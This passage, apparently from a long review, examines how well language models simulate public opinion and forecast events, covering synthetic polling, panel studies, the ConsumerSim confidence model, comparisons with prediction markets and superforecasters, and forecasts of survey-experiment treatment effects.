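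Correcting synthetic polls by shifting every result a few points to the right would have made Verasight's Senate forecasts worse, because they were already too Republican. The lean seems to depend on both the model and how researchers build the sample, so a correction that works for one system may not work for another.

### Following the same people

Elections and ordinary polls show only the net change in opinion. Suppose 100 of 1,000 residents stop approving of the mayor in June and another 100 start. Separate polls before and after June would show no change, although a fifth of the residents changed their minds. Researchers track these individual changes with a panel, in which they interview the same people repeatedly in rounds called waves.

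Panels also allow a test called next-wave prediction, in which the model predicts a person's answer in the next wave from their answers in earlier waves. The no-change baseline, which repeats the person's last answer, is often hard to beat.

A simulated panel can show change when there is none. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) measured how often two independent answers from the same persona fell on opposite sides of the middle of the scale. Among real people surveyed ten days apart, this happened in 8.1% of cases. With one of Alibaba's Qwen models, it happened in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases for standard personas, even though no time had passed. With Google's Gemma, nearly every type of persona switched less often than people did. With the paper's own method, the rate was 7.4% on Qwen, close to the human figure, but only 0.4% on Gemma.

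In a simulated panel of 1,000 Qwen personas, about 150 to 180 would appear to change sides on a typical question between two waves. Most of these changes might cancel out in the total, but an analyst using the panel to find persuadable voters would mistake noise for real changes of opinion.

### What larger models improve

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, examined whether these problems will shrink as models grow. They chose three tasks:

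- predicting how groups of people in different countries answered the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey
- predicting people's next choice in psychology experiments
- next-wave prediction in Americans' Changing Lives, a panel study with six waves between 1986 and 2019

In the last task, the model had a person's answers from the earlier waves and predicted the answers from 2019.

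Ziems and colleagues first tested 85 models with the same design and training text but different amounts of training computation. They fitted the relationship

log L ≈ α + β log C

where L is the model's loss (lower means better predictions), C is the amount of computation and β is negative. Under this law, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^β. If β is −0.1, for example, the loss falls by about 21% each time. The law fitted all three tasks well. Computation explained 85% of the variation in loss on survey answers, 97% on experiments and 88% on next-wave prediction.

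They then used 35 openly available models, some much larger, to convert loss into accuracy. Yi 1.5, with 34 billion parameters, predicted the next wave best, getting 65% of the 2019 answers right. They estimate that gaining another 5 percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much computation. They also estimate that about 83 times as much could almost eliminate the error on survey answers from Myanmar, one of the populations that models predicted worst. Forecasting people's later answers therefore seems to improve more slowly with computation than simulating present opinion.

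The exact multiples are less reliable than the ranking. Ziems and colleagues put the ceiling for next-wave accuracy at 77%, which we can reconstruct by assuming that accuracy rises linearly as loss falls. Cutting the loss by 0.36 gains 5 points, so cutting it from 0.9 to zero would add 0.9/0.36 × 5 = 12.5 points to the present 65%. But a model with zero loss would give every correct answer a probability of 100%, so its accuracy would also be 100%. The relationship between loss and accuracy therefore can't stay linear all the way to zero loss.

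The Myanmar estimate has a similar problem. It subtracts 0.25 from the error for every tenfold increase in computation, so an error of 0.48 reaches zero at about 83 times the computation. Under the law above, the error never reaches zero. If β were −0.25, the same increase would cut it to about 0.16. Ziems and colleagues advise treating their extrapolations as rough magnitudes.

Next-wave prediction may improve slowly because a model can't learn from any amount of training text what happened to a particular person between waves. Eight years passed between the last two waves, and in that time people lost jobs, fell ill, married and were widowed. Some of the error may therefore be due to chance, as it was with the cascades on Twitter.

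The study covers only base models, which are trained just to predict text, and none of them could search for news or reason at length before answering. The panel also follows people's lives and wellbeing over decades, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a population reacts to a news event.

### When opinion moves suddenly

The closest test of sudden shifts uses consumer confidence, an index of how people feel about their finances and the economy. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes ConsumerSim, a system that simulates about 1,750 American households a month. Each household keeps its previous view unless economic figures or front-page news give it a reason to change. ConsumerSim adds up the changes and applies them to last month's index, so it forecasts only the movement from a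 no-change baseline.

Over 147 months from July 2014, ConsumerSim's forecasts of the University of Michigan's index were off by an average of 2.94 points, compared with 3.26 for the no-change baseline, which gives a skill of about 0.10. From 2023 on, after the period Lin and colleagues used to tune the system, its skill was about 0.07, and a standard time-series method did almost as well (3.34 points against 3.33). Its skill for Europe in the same years was higher, at about 0.19. A language model that received the same figures and news and forecast the American index directly was off by an average of 3.47 points over the whole period, which is worse than assuming no change.

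Small average gains are expected if most months are quiet. The ten largest monthly moves account for 41% of the squared movement in the index. In those months, ConsumerSim's forecasts captured 46% of the size of the moves, compared with 8% for the best statistical method and, by construction, none for the no-change baseline.

However, most of this success comes from the start of the pandemic. The table groups the ten months by date and shows the skill calculated from the errors Lin and colleagues report for each month.

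| Months | Average size of move | ConsumerSim's average error | Skill over no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and April 2020 | 14.6 | 4.0 | 0.73 |
| Four other months up to 2022 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 0.17 |
| Four months after 2022 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 0.15 |
| All ten | 9.95 | 6.7 | 0.33 |

In the four months after 2022, ConsumerSim was the most accurate of eight forecasters only once. Its forecast for June 2025, when a tariff truce helped raise the index by 8.5 points, was off by 8.4 points.

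Leakage is a concern for the pandemic months because the model could often identify the period even after Lin and colleagues removed dates from the inputs. But they found that ConsumerSim's lead over the no-change baseline was largest in months whose index value the model could not recall, so simple memorization is unlikely to explain the lead.

ConsumerSim used news from the same month, so it was tested on estimating the public's reaction to shocks that had already happened. It did not predict any of the shocks themselves. These estimates are useful when the official survey takes weeks to come out, but a forecast made in January 2020 would also have needed to anticipate the lockdowns.

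Lin and colleagues then tested the model on events it could not have seen. They surveyed 1,034 American adults three times between September and November 2026, a period that included the midterm elections and a fall in share prices. ConsumerSim used only each person's answers from the first wave and the news published before each later wave.

Over the eight weeks, the gap in confidence between Democrats and Republicans moved by 11.2 points in the Democrats' favor. ConsumerSim predicted a move of 18.3 points in the same direction. It got the direction right in 13 of 14 comparisons between groups, such as people with and without shares. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.93, or 0.77 without the comparisons that involved party.

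The system could roughly predict how groups would react to widely reported events, but it could barely predict which individuals would change. After accounting for where each person started, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.089, which explains less than 1% of the remaining variation. Lin and colleagues found no relationship during the quiet first month, or among people who followed economic news less than once a week.

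### Wars and public sympathy

Consumer confidence is a favorable case in one respect, because researchers have measured it every month for decades and economists know a lot about what moves it. There is much less evidence on wars, scandals and attacks.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (2025) used language models to simulate social media users' opinions after Russia invaded Ukraine, and compared them with real users' opinions. The simulated users responded to one major event a day from February 24 to March 13, 2022. The paper's own system matched the average and spread of real users' opinions better than the alternatives did. But the simulation began on the day of the invasion, so it could not show whether the system would have predicted how opinion changed when the war began. The researchers also chose the daily events in hindsight.

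*Debiasing International Attitudes* (2025) covers a longer period and a question closer to sympathy. It fed dated news to language-model agents to reproduce 21 years of American attitudes toward China, then compared the results with surveys. Economic and political news tended to make the agents' views more negative, while news about technology, culture and sports made them more positive. This study also reconstructed a known past, and recent training text contains many accounts of how American opinion of China worsened.

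A harder test would be to record a language model's forecast of public sympathy before a war, scandal or attack, or at least before the first polls after it, and score the forecast against those polls. No published study appears to have done this. Answers to Gallup's yearly question about Israelis and Palestinians give a rough idea of the baseline such a forecast would have to beat.

Gallup's *Less Than Half in U.S. Now Sympathetic Toward Israelis* (2025) reported that the share siding with the Israelis had fallen from 51% to 46% in a year, while the share siding with the Palestinians had risen six points to 33%. A forecaster could have used these figures in March 2025 to predict the next poll. The trend forecast below assumes that each share repeats the previous year's change.

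| Sympathize more with | 2024 | 2025 | No-change forecast for 2026 | Trend forecast for 2026 | Actual 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israelis | 51 | 46 | 46 | 41 | 36 |
| Palestinians | 27 | 33 | 33 | 39 | 41 |

The no-change forecast misses by 10 and 8 points, an average of 9. The trend forecast misses by 5 and 2, an average of 3.5, which gives it a skill of 1 − 3.5/9, or about 0.61. A language model with the same score would only have matched a straight line drawn through the earlier figures. Trend forecasts can also fail because opinion can reverse. The Palestinians' share, for example, had reached 31% before falling back to 27% by 2024. A fair test would compare the model with both simple forecasts over many questions, including some on which opinion reversed or hardly moved.

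The date of the forecast matters just as much. In September 2025, five months before Gallup's 2026 poll, a New York Times and Siena poll had already found that Americans' sympathies had flipped, as The Jerusalem Post noted. A model with web search could have found that result in January 2026 and reasonably predicted a narrow Palestinian lead in Gallup's poll. That forecast would not show whether the model could foresee a change in sympathy before pollsters had measured it.

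The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 4 points, according to the news station WTOP. If the earlier polls had a similar margin, the five-point fall in sympathy for the Israelis between 2024 and 2025 could be sampling error. A yearly question also gives researchers only one new result a year, so they would need to forecast many sympathy questions at once to learn anything soon.

A model could also forecast the headline figure correctly for the wrong reason, by expecting Americans' views of Palestinians to improve. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of Israelis have grown increasingly negative* (2026) found that opinion of Israelis had worsened over several years while views of Palestinians had held fairly steady.

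The change also varied widely by age and party. Among Americans aged 35 to 54, Gallup found a 12-point lead for the Israelis in 2025 and an 18-point lead for the Palestinians in 2026. Among those aged 55 and older, the Israelis still led by 18 points in 2026. YouGov's *Americans are split about whom they sympathize with more* (2026) found that almost all the movement on its own version of the question was among Democrats. A silicon sample that gave each group its usual opinion would have missed the reversal among 35- to 54-year-olds, because through 2025 they usually sympathized more with the Israelis.

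## Forecasting against prediction markets and expert forecasters

Prediction markets are much harder to beat than a straight line through two Gallup polls. On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people bet money on whether a specific event will happen by a given date. The questions cover approval ratings, elections, box-office takings, song charts and which words a politician will use in a speech. The price at any moment works as a public forecast, so researchers can compare it with a language model's forecast from the same moment.

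### From a price to a probability

Suppose a market asks in early June whether the president's approval in a named polling average will be at least 41.0% on June 30. A Yes contract pays $1 if it is and nothing if it isn't, and a No contract does the reverse. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% expects to profit by buying Yes at 61 cents, and such purchases push the price up until traders as a group see no more bargains. If No costs 41 cents, the two prices add up to $1.02. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, attribute such gaps to trading fees and rescale the prices to add up to 1:

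0.61 / (0.61 + 0.41) = 0.60

A language model asked at the same moment forecasts 0.75. If the average is 41.2% on June 30, the model's Brier score is (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 and the market's is (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. If the average is 40.9%, the model scores 0.5625 and the market 0.36. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) defines the model's edge as the market's score minus the model's, so a model that copies the market price has an edge of zero. Here the edge is either +0.0975 or −0.2025. Because the possible loss is larger than the possible gain, the model has a positive average edge over many such questions only if the answer is Yes more than 67.5% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts.

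Detecting a real edge over the market takes many questions. For a model that typically differs from the price by 15 points, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that about 350 resolved questions give an 80% chance of detecting an average edge of 0.02, and that an edge of 0.01 needs about 1,400. An edge of 0.02 is already impressive, since it is roughly what such a model would have if its probabilities were exactly right every time (0.15² = 0.0225). The calculation assumes that questions are independent, but one surprise can decide many markets at once. The 72,136 markets in Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues' benchmark, belong to only 1,367 events.

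The difficulty of an approval question also depends on how close the threshold is to the current polling average. If the average is 41.3% and usually moves by about half a point in the time left, a normal curve gives a 73% chance that it will end at or above 41.0%. A model could arrive at a forecast of 0.75 this way without knowing anything about how the public will feel in June. If the average is 44%, every sensible forecaster will give Yes a probability near 1 and get a Brier score close to zero. A low Brier score on approval questions may therefore show only that most thresholds were far from the current figure. The informative cases are those in which the threshold was close and the model still did better than the market price.

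### Catching up with superforecasters

Researchers also compare models with superforecasters, people who have repeatedly finished near the top in forecasting competitions. The main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 questions. A program generates half of them from templates, using conflict records, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Metaculus.

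Superforecasters began well ahead of language models. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov list early Brier scores of 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best language model. A later update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, showed that the public had fallen from second place to 22nd, behind many models, but superforecasters still led GPT-4.5, with a score of 0.081 against 0.101. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which includes a model tested in October 2025, put the lead at 0.017 and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

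Language models seem to have matched superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, the strongest, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, it scored 76.6 on those questions as of August 11, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters, on the benchmark's index, where higher is better.

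The evidence for parity is weaker than the ranking suggests. The institute could not rule out equal accuracy (the one-sided p-value for Cassi was 0.41), but that does not show that the two are equal. The human forecasts come from 39 superforecasters who made them once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The latest models answered entirely different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing steadily improving models with human forecasts that are two years old. Good Judgment sells superforecasting and has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and no results appear to be out yet.

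Metaculus, a forecasting site, has people and bots answer the same questions in the same season, which avoids the problem. In the latest results, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and far too small a gap to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the professionals still outscored every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points, so only the best systems have caught up.

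Much of the improvement may come from thorough research. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how the company's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. He argues that human forecasters often substitute judgment for analysis they don't have time to do. Such research should help with questions about approval ratings, since an agent can check which polls are due and how each pollster usually leans. It helps less when the relevant information does not exist yet.

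### Models that copy the price

ForecastBench gives forecasters, including the superforecasters, the market price from ten days before their answers are due. High scores on market questions may therefore mainly reflect the traders' skill.

Dominus checked this with 423,396 resolved forecasts. The benchmark's index is

index = (1 − √adjusted Brier score) × 100

so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 0.5 scores about 50. The institute runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Without it, they scored 51.5. With it, they scored 68.1. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' own adjustments made the forecasts worse on average.

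More sophisticated entries also mostly failed to improve on the market. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for multiple tests. This comparison puts the entries at a slight disadvantage because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more recent than the price in the prompt. About a quarter of the entries on the public leaderboard were more accurate than the older price, but no test was done to see whether this was due to chance.

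Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the fresher price in uncorrected tests. Dominus considers it fair to leave these two uncorrected because others had singled them out beforehand. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human reference since 2024, but it is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because of its high score on this same leaderboard.

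A forecast close to the market price does not prove copying. Two good forecasters with the same information should often agree, and some entrants may look up live prices themselves. An ordinary user may not care where an accurate probability came from. But someone who wants to know how the public will react to an unreleased advertisement has no market price to use, and the baseline models' 51.5 suggests that forecasts may be less accurate without one. Those models lacked the search tools and elaborate procedures of the leading entries, so the best systems probably lose less accuracy, though the published standings do not show how much less.

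### Forecasts from the question alone

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without giving them market prices, search results or any other information. On questions from the later period, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall rate of Yes answers would have scored 0.216, so the models' error was 11% to 15% lower. A newer version of Claude Opus did slightly worse than an older one.

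The table shows three of the Claude models' Brier scores for some of the categories.

| Category | Questions | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 64 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.219 |
| Entertainment | 14 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.160 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.229 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.208 |
| All categories | about 1,500 | 0.186 | 0.183 | 0.192 |

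The entertainment scores provide almost no evidence of forecasting skill, even though they look good. The paper's intervals imply that a model's squared error varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the average is uncertain by about ±0.10 with 14 questions and ±0.05 with 64. If only one in ten entertainment questions resolved Yes, always forecasting 10% would score 0.09, much better than all three models. About half of the questions are also in a category called "other", which could contain almost anything.

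Li and colleagues didn't compare the models with market prices, so their study doesn't show how far the models trailed the traders. It also doesn't show how well the same models would do with a search engine.

### Leakage, and models told to forget

Li and colleagues started their later period on June 30, 2025, to keep it beyond the models' training data. But they based that date on the earliest Claude cutoff, and they list a cutoff of January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6, so some of the "future" questions had resolved before that model's training data ended. This overlap doesn't seem to have helped much, since Opus 4.1, which had the earliest cutoff of the four models, scored best.

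Li and colleagues cite research from the same year showing that telling a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date doesn't make it forecast like a model that never had that information. A model trained on reports of Argentina's 2022 World Cup win can avoid mentioning the result and still give Argentina a suspiciously high probability. It is safer to use a model whose training ended before the events.

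The models also did worse on heavily traded markets than on lightly traded ones, but only in the later period. Li and colleagues conclude that prominent events are hard to forecast when they are new, but easy when the model has memorized them from its training data. The heavily traded questions from that period may instead have had less certain outcomes.

Leaks through search are harder to judge. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews a system called AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters. The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. If each forecast used 20 results and the leaks were spread evenly, about 28% of forecasts would have included at least one, easily enough to account for the lead of 0.003. A live test avoided the problem but covered only 64 markets, too few to show whether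 the system or the market was more accurate.

### Song charts and elections on a frozen Reddit

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) addressed leakage from both training data and search results. It tested nine open models that were older than the events and let them search only an archive of Reddit posts written before a set date. The test covered 216 Polymarket questions, with nearly equal numbers of Yes and No answers. Searching improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. The best, Qwen3-32B, improved from 0.234 to 0.179. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25.

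The method of choosing questions probably made the searches look better than they were. An automated judge that already had the correct answers looked for evidence on Reddit and kept only the questions for which that evidence was strong.

The effect of searching varied by subject. For each question, the researchers counted how many models went from wrong to right after searching and subtracted those that went from right to wrong. The total was +16 for sports and +12 for awards, but −31 for entertainment, −7 for elections and politics, and −7 for celebrities and social media.

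Nearly all of the entertainment questions asked whether a particular song would be number one on the Billboard chart that week, and nearly all of the answers were No. Without search, the models stayed near that base rate and were usually right, but when they searched, they found excited fans and treated their excitement as evidence. If 1 song in 20 reaches number one, forecasting 5% for every song gives an average Brier score of 0.0475. If fan posts raise every forecast to 40%, the score worsens to 0.17.

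This is the closest any of the market studies comes to testing forecasts of mass attention, and it shows one way such forecasts can fail. Enthusiastic fans write most of the posts about a new song, and the many people who won't listen to it write nothing. The same problem could affect a forecast of public sympathy that relied on posts from the most committed supporters. However, the models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and could read only Reddit. A stronger model with streaming figures might do much better, but Li and colleagues' 14 entertainment questions can't show whether it would.

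None of the market benchmarks publishes separate results for approval ratings, box office, search trends or what public figures will say, and overall scores don't show how well a model forecasts them. If such questions make up 5% of a benchmark, a model could lose to the market by 0.10 on them, beat it by 0.026 on the others and still beat it by about 0.02 overall. Scores from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable either, because the questions differ in difficulty and papers often omit details of the agent setup. Xu and colleagues, in their survey of forecasting agents, decline to rank systems across papers for this reason.

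### Thin markets

The comparison also assumes that the market is a good forecaster, which on the whole it is. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions from four platforms, in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some important areas.

Individual markets can be much less reliable, especially if few people trade in them. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* counts 2,821 markets on risks such as wars and epidemics, with $3.8 billion in total trading. The average per market is about $1.3 million, but the median is $82,000. In a thin market, one careless order can move the price by several points. Random errors in the price with a standard deviation of 10 points add 0.10² = 0.01 to the market's average Brier score.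 A model no better than the traders' real opinion could then appear to beat the market by 0.01.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov plan to use only the most heavily traded questions. That makes the price more trustworthy, but it favors subjects that already have the public's attention. They have not yet published results for real models. Their leaderboard is a simulation that uses model names as labels, so it is not evidence about those models. Cheng, Liu and Long (2026), in *PolyBench*, recorded the order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, alongside the news for 38,666 markets. The order book shows which prices a small bet could move, so researchers can give those prices less weight.

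Trading results are an imperfect measure of forecasting skill, because a model can estimate probabilities well and still lose money. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six leading models traded with real money for 57 days. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, all six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, but the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. Such a large difference between the two sites suggests that the results depend heavily on fees, timing and bet size.

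Yang and colleagues found that many models in Prophet Arena were well calibrated but incorporated new information more slowly than the markets as the outcome approached, even though all the models received recent news and prices. Public reactions often change within hours, so a slow forecaster would miss the changes that matter most to a campaign responding to a scandal.

### Topics that nobody has asked about

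Every question in these tests names its subject, so the forecaster only has to judge one outcome, with a deadline and a rule for settling it. By the time a market opens on whether a song will reach number one, someone has already noticed the song. To predict which new topic will seize the public's attention, a forecaster has to pick it out of thousands of possibilities, most of which nobody has written down.

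A forecaster can excel at the first task and have no ability at the second. Suppose a model assigns a 30% chance each week to a political scandal big enough to dominate the news. If such scandals occur in 30% of weeks, the model is perfectly calibrated, even though it never predicts which politician will be involved. To test the second, harder skill, researchers could have a model list ten little-known subjects every Monday and count how many were among that week's fastest-rising searches. The model would need to beat a baseline list of subjects that were already rising on Sunday. None of the benchmarks above includes such a test.

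The usual forecasting methods also have the least information to draw on when events are unprecedented. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one within months. A single surprise is weak evidence, but Alexander describes it as part of a pattern in which good forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

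Someone trying to influence the public needs a conditional forecast, such as how approval would change if a certain video came out. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast may not give the video's effect. A campaign might release the video only when its candidate is already in trouble, so low approval would follow the video without being caused by it. Prediction markets can't settle the causal question, because they pay out on what happened and nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. The institute is therefore testing models on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows.

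## Predicting which messages change minds: forecasts of experimental results

Researchers can't rerun real events with a different message, but a randomized experiment is a good substitute. In a typical survey experiment, they split respondents at random, show one group a message and the other a neutral text or nothing, and then ask everyone the same question. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. Anyone choosing between messages needs to know this effect for each one, which even an accurate forecast of next month's opinion level doesn't provide.

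A model can predict a message's effect well but levels of support badly, or the reverse. Suppose 44% of residents who see no message support a new tram line, compared with 47% of those who read a message about traffic, so the effect is 3 points. A model that predicts 54% and 57% misses both levels by 10 points but gets the effect exactly right, because the errors cancel. A model that predicts 45% for both groups misses the levels by only 1 and 2 points but wrongly predicts no effect.

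### Seventy survey experiments

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* is the best-known test of whether models can predict such effects. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) built an archive of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The original researchers had all registered their designs in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

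Hewitt and colleagues got their forecasts from silicon samples. They included in each prompt the text that one of the experimental groups had seen, then compared GPT-4's average answers across the groups, as they would with human respondents. GPT-4 therefore never had to estimate an effect directly.

The correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the measured effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. It was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished and could not have been in GPT-4's training data, so memorized results can't fully explain its accuracy. The two sets contained different experiments, so the higher correlation doesn't show that GPT-4 was better at forecasting unpublished work.

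The final version appeared in Nature in July 2026 as *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues. By then the archive had 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts, which is usually better than one person's. Open-weight models also did well. Steve Bickley (2026), an economist at Queensland University of Technology who was not involved in the study, points out that combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone, so the people must have known something that GPT-4's forecasts missed.

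Language models seem to have gained this ability quickly. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 human experts and 0.07 for those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor.

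### Ranking messages and measuring their effects

GPT-4 was much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. According to Bickley, its predictions in the Nature study were about twice as large as the real effects. Correlation doesn't reflect this error. If a model predicts that three messages will raise support by 8, 4 and 2 points, and the true effects are 4, 2 and 1, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is double the true effect.

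The predictions miss by 4, 2 and 1 points, exactly as much as a forecast that none of the messages would have any effect. The model is therefore no better than that baseline at predicting the size of the effects, but a campaign that can afford only one message would still choose the right one by following its predictions. A campaign using them to decide whether a message is worth its cost could make an expensive mistake.

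Users can't correct every prediction by halving it, because the right correction varies. In the headline tests that Persson and colleagues used, GPT-4o mini's estimate was already too small, so halving it would have made it less accurate. To work out the correction, users need results from real people responding to something similar.

A high correlation across many experiments can also hide poor rankings within each one. Suppose three messages about an obscure tram line have effects of 8, 9 and 10 points, and three about abortion have effects of 0, 1 and 2. A model predicts 10, 9 and 8 for the tram messages and 2, 1 and 0 for the abortion messages. It ranks the messages backwards on both issues, but the correlation across all six is 0.92 because it correctly predicts that people are easier to persuade about the tram line than about abortion. This doesn't help a campaign that has already chosen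 its issue and needs to choose a message.

Megastudies test many interventions on the same outcome, so they are closer to the choice a campaign faces between messages. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies covering 606 effects. The correlations between its predictions and the measured effects were lower than in the main archive but comparable to those for pooled expert forecasts, so a campaign that asked a panel of experts instead would probably not have done much better.

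Campaigns also want to know whom a message will persuade. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues tried to reproduce 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The simulations reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the size of one effect depends on another factor, such as the respondent's age or a second feature of the message.

In the Nature study, GPT-4 did fairly well across demographic groups, but Bickley reports that it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Pew's digital twins did especially badly on Republicans. The results are compatible because Pew tested opinion levels, and a model can accurately predict how much a message will shift Republicans' opinions even if it misjudges what those opinions are.

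### Newer models and unseen results

GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the largest test of current models on unseen results is Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). She gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked directly for the expected effects, without web search. All the results came out after the models' reported training cutoffs. The interventions were not limited to messages and included school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food assistance.

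Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome so that results on different scales could be compared. Across 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.040 for forecasting no effect every time and 0.035 for using the average effect from the other papers. Astra's error was therefore nearly 50% lower than that of the no-effect forecast. Where Vivalt could subtract the error caused by sampling in the studies themselves, it was 62% lower.

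The newer models' forecasts were also much closer to the actual effect sizes. A line fitted to the reported effects against the forecasts had a slope of 0.86 for both Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5. Forecasts that were consistently twice too large would give a slope of 0.5. The models' uncertainty estimates were also reasonably accurate. Each model gave ranges that should have contained the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, they contained it between 75% and 83% of the time.

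This is strong evidence that models can forecast treatment effects, but attitude change may be harder to forecast. Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, which is about 2.7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split, where one SD is 50 points. An error of that size would matter little for an intervention that moves people by 10 points, but it would make a message that moves them by 2 hard to tell from one that does nothing. Vivalt's sample contained many large effects, and errors may be smaller when the effects are small. She also chose studies with detailed plans, and longer plans tended to produce better forecasts.

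Progress between recent models was modest. On the same 862 effects, GPT-5.1 had a mean squared error of 0.030, and the four models between it and Astra had errors of about 0.023. Vivalt's study used different models and a different method from the earlier tests, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement in predicted effect sizes came from asking models for the effect directly instead of simulating respondents.

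### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

The true effect of a new message is unknown, so researchers often check simulated respondents by comparing their answers with those of real people. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether this check works. Li and Ji had three small models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) answer for each of the 59,508 participants in an experiment that tested 11 climate interventions across 62 countries.

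On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' answers were off by an average of 24 to 26 points per person, about the same as simple regressions fitted to human data (23 to 24 points). But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' estimates. Across countries, how realistic the answers were had almost no relationship with how accurately the models estimated the treatment effects (a rank correlation of 0.10).

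Trying to make the answers more realistic could make the predicted effects less accurate. When Li and Ji added examples from similar respondents to the prompt, the error in individual answers fell for all three models, but the error in the effects rose in eight of nine comparisons. Claude 3 Haiku's error on how much people would do for the environment rose from 8 points to 44. A researcher who had only the control group's answers would have picked this prompt because it reduced the error in individual answers.

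The models responded to the arguments in the messages, at least when predicting attitudes. When Li and Ji reversed the persuasive force of a message about the scientific consensus on climate change, the predicted effect on belief fell by 4.5 points. The predicted effect on action fell by only 1.3 points, and it rose by 3.5 points when they removed the persuasive force instead of reversing it. The models seem to have predicted action partly from belief, since the correlation between the two was 0.39 in the simulated answers but only 0.11 among real participants.

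These were small, cheap models, and Vivalt's results suggest that the best current ones would do better. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on individual responses from past experiments and found that the models' simulations became more accurate. But a model trained this way can learn how people usually answer without learning how a new message would change those answers, so its predictions of effects still need to be checked separately.

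### Sympathy appeals and taking sides

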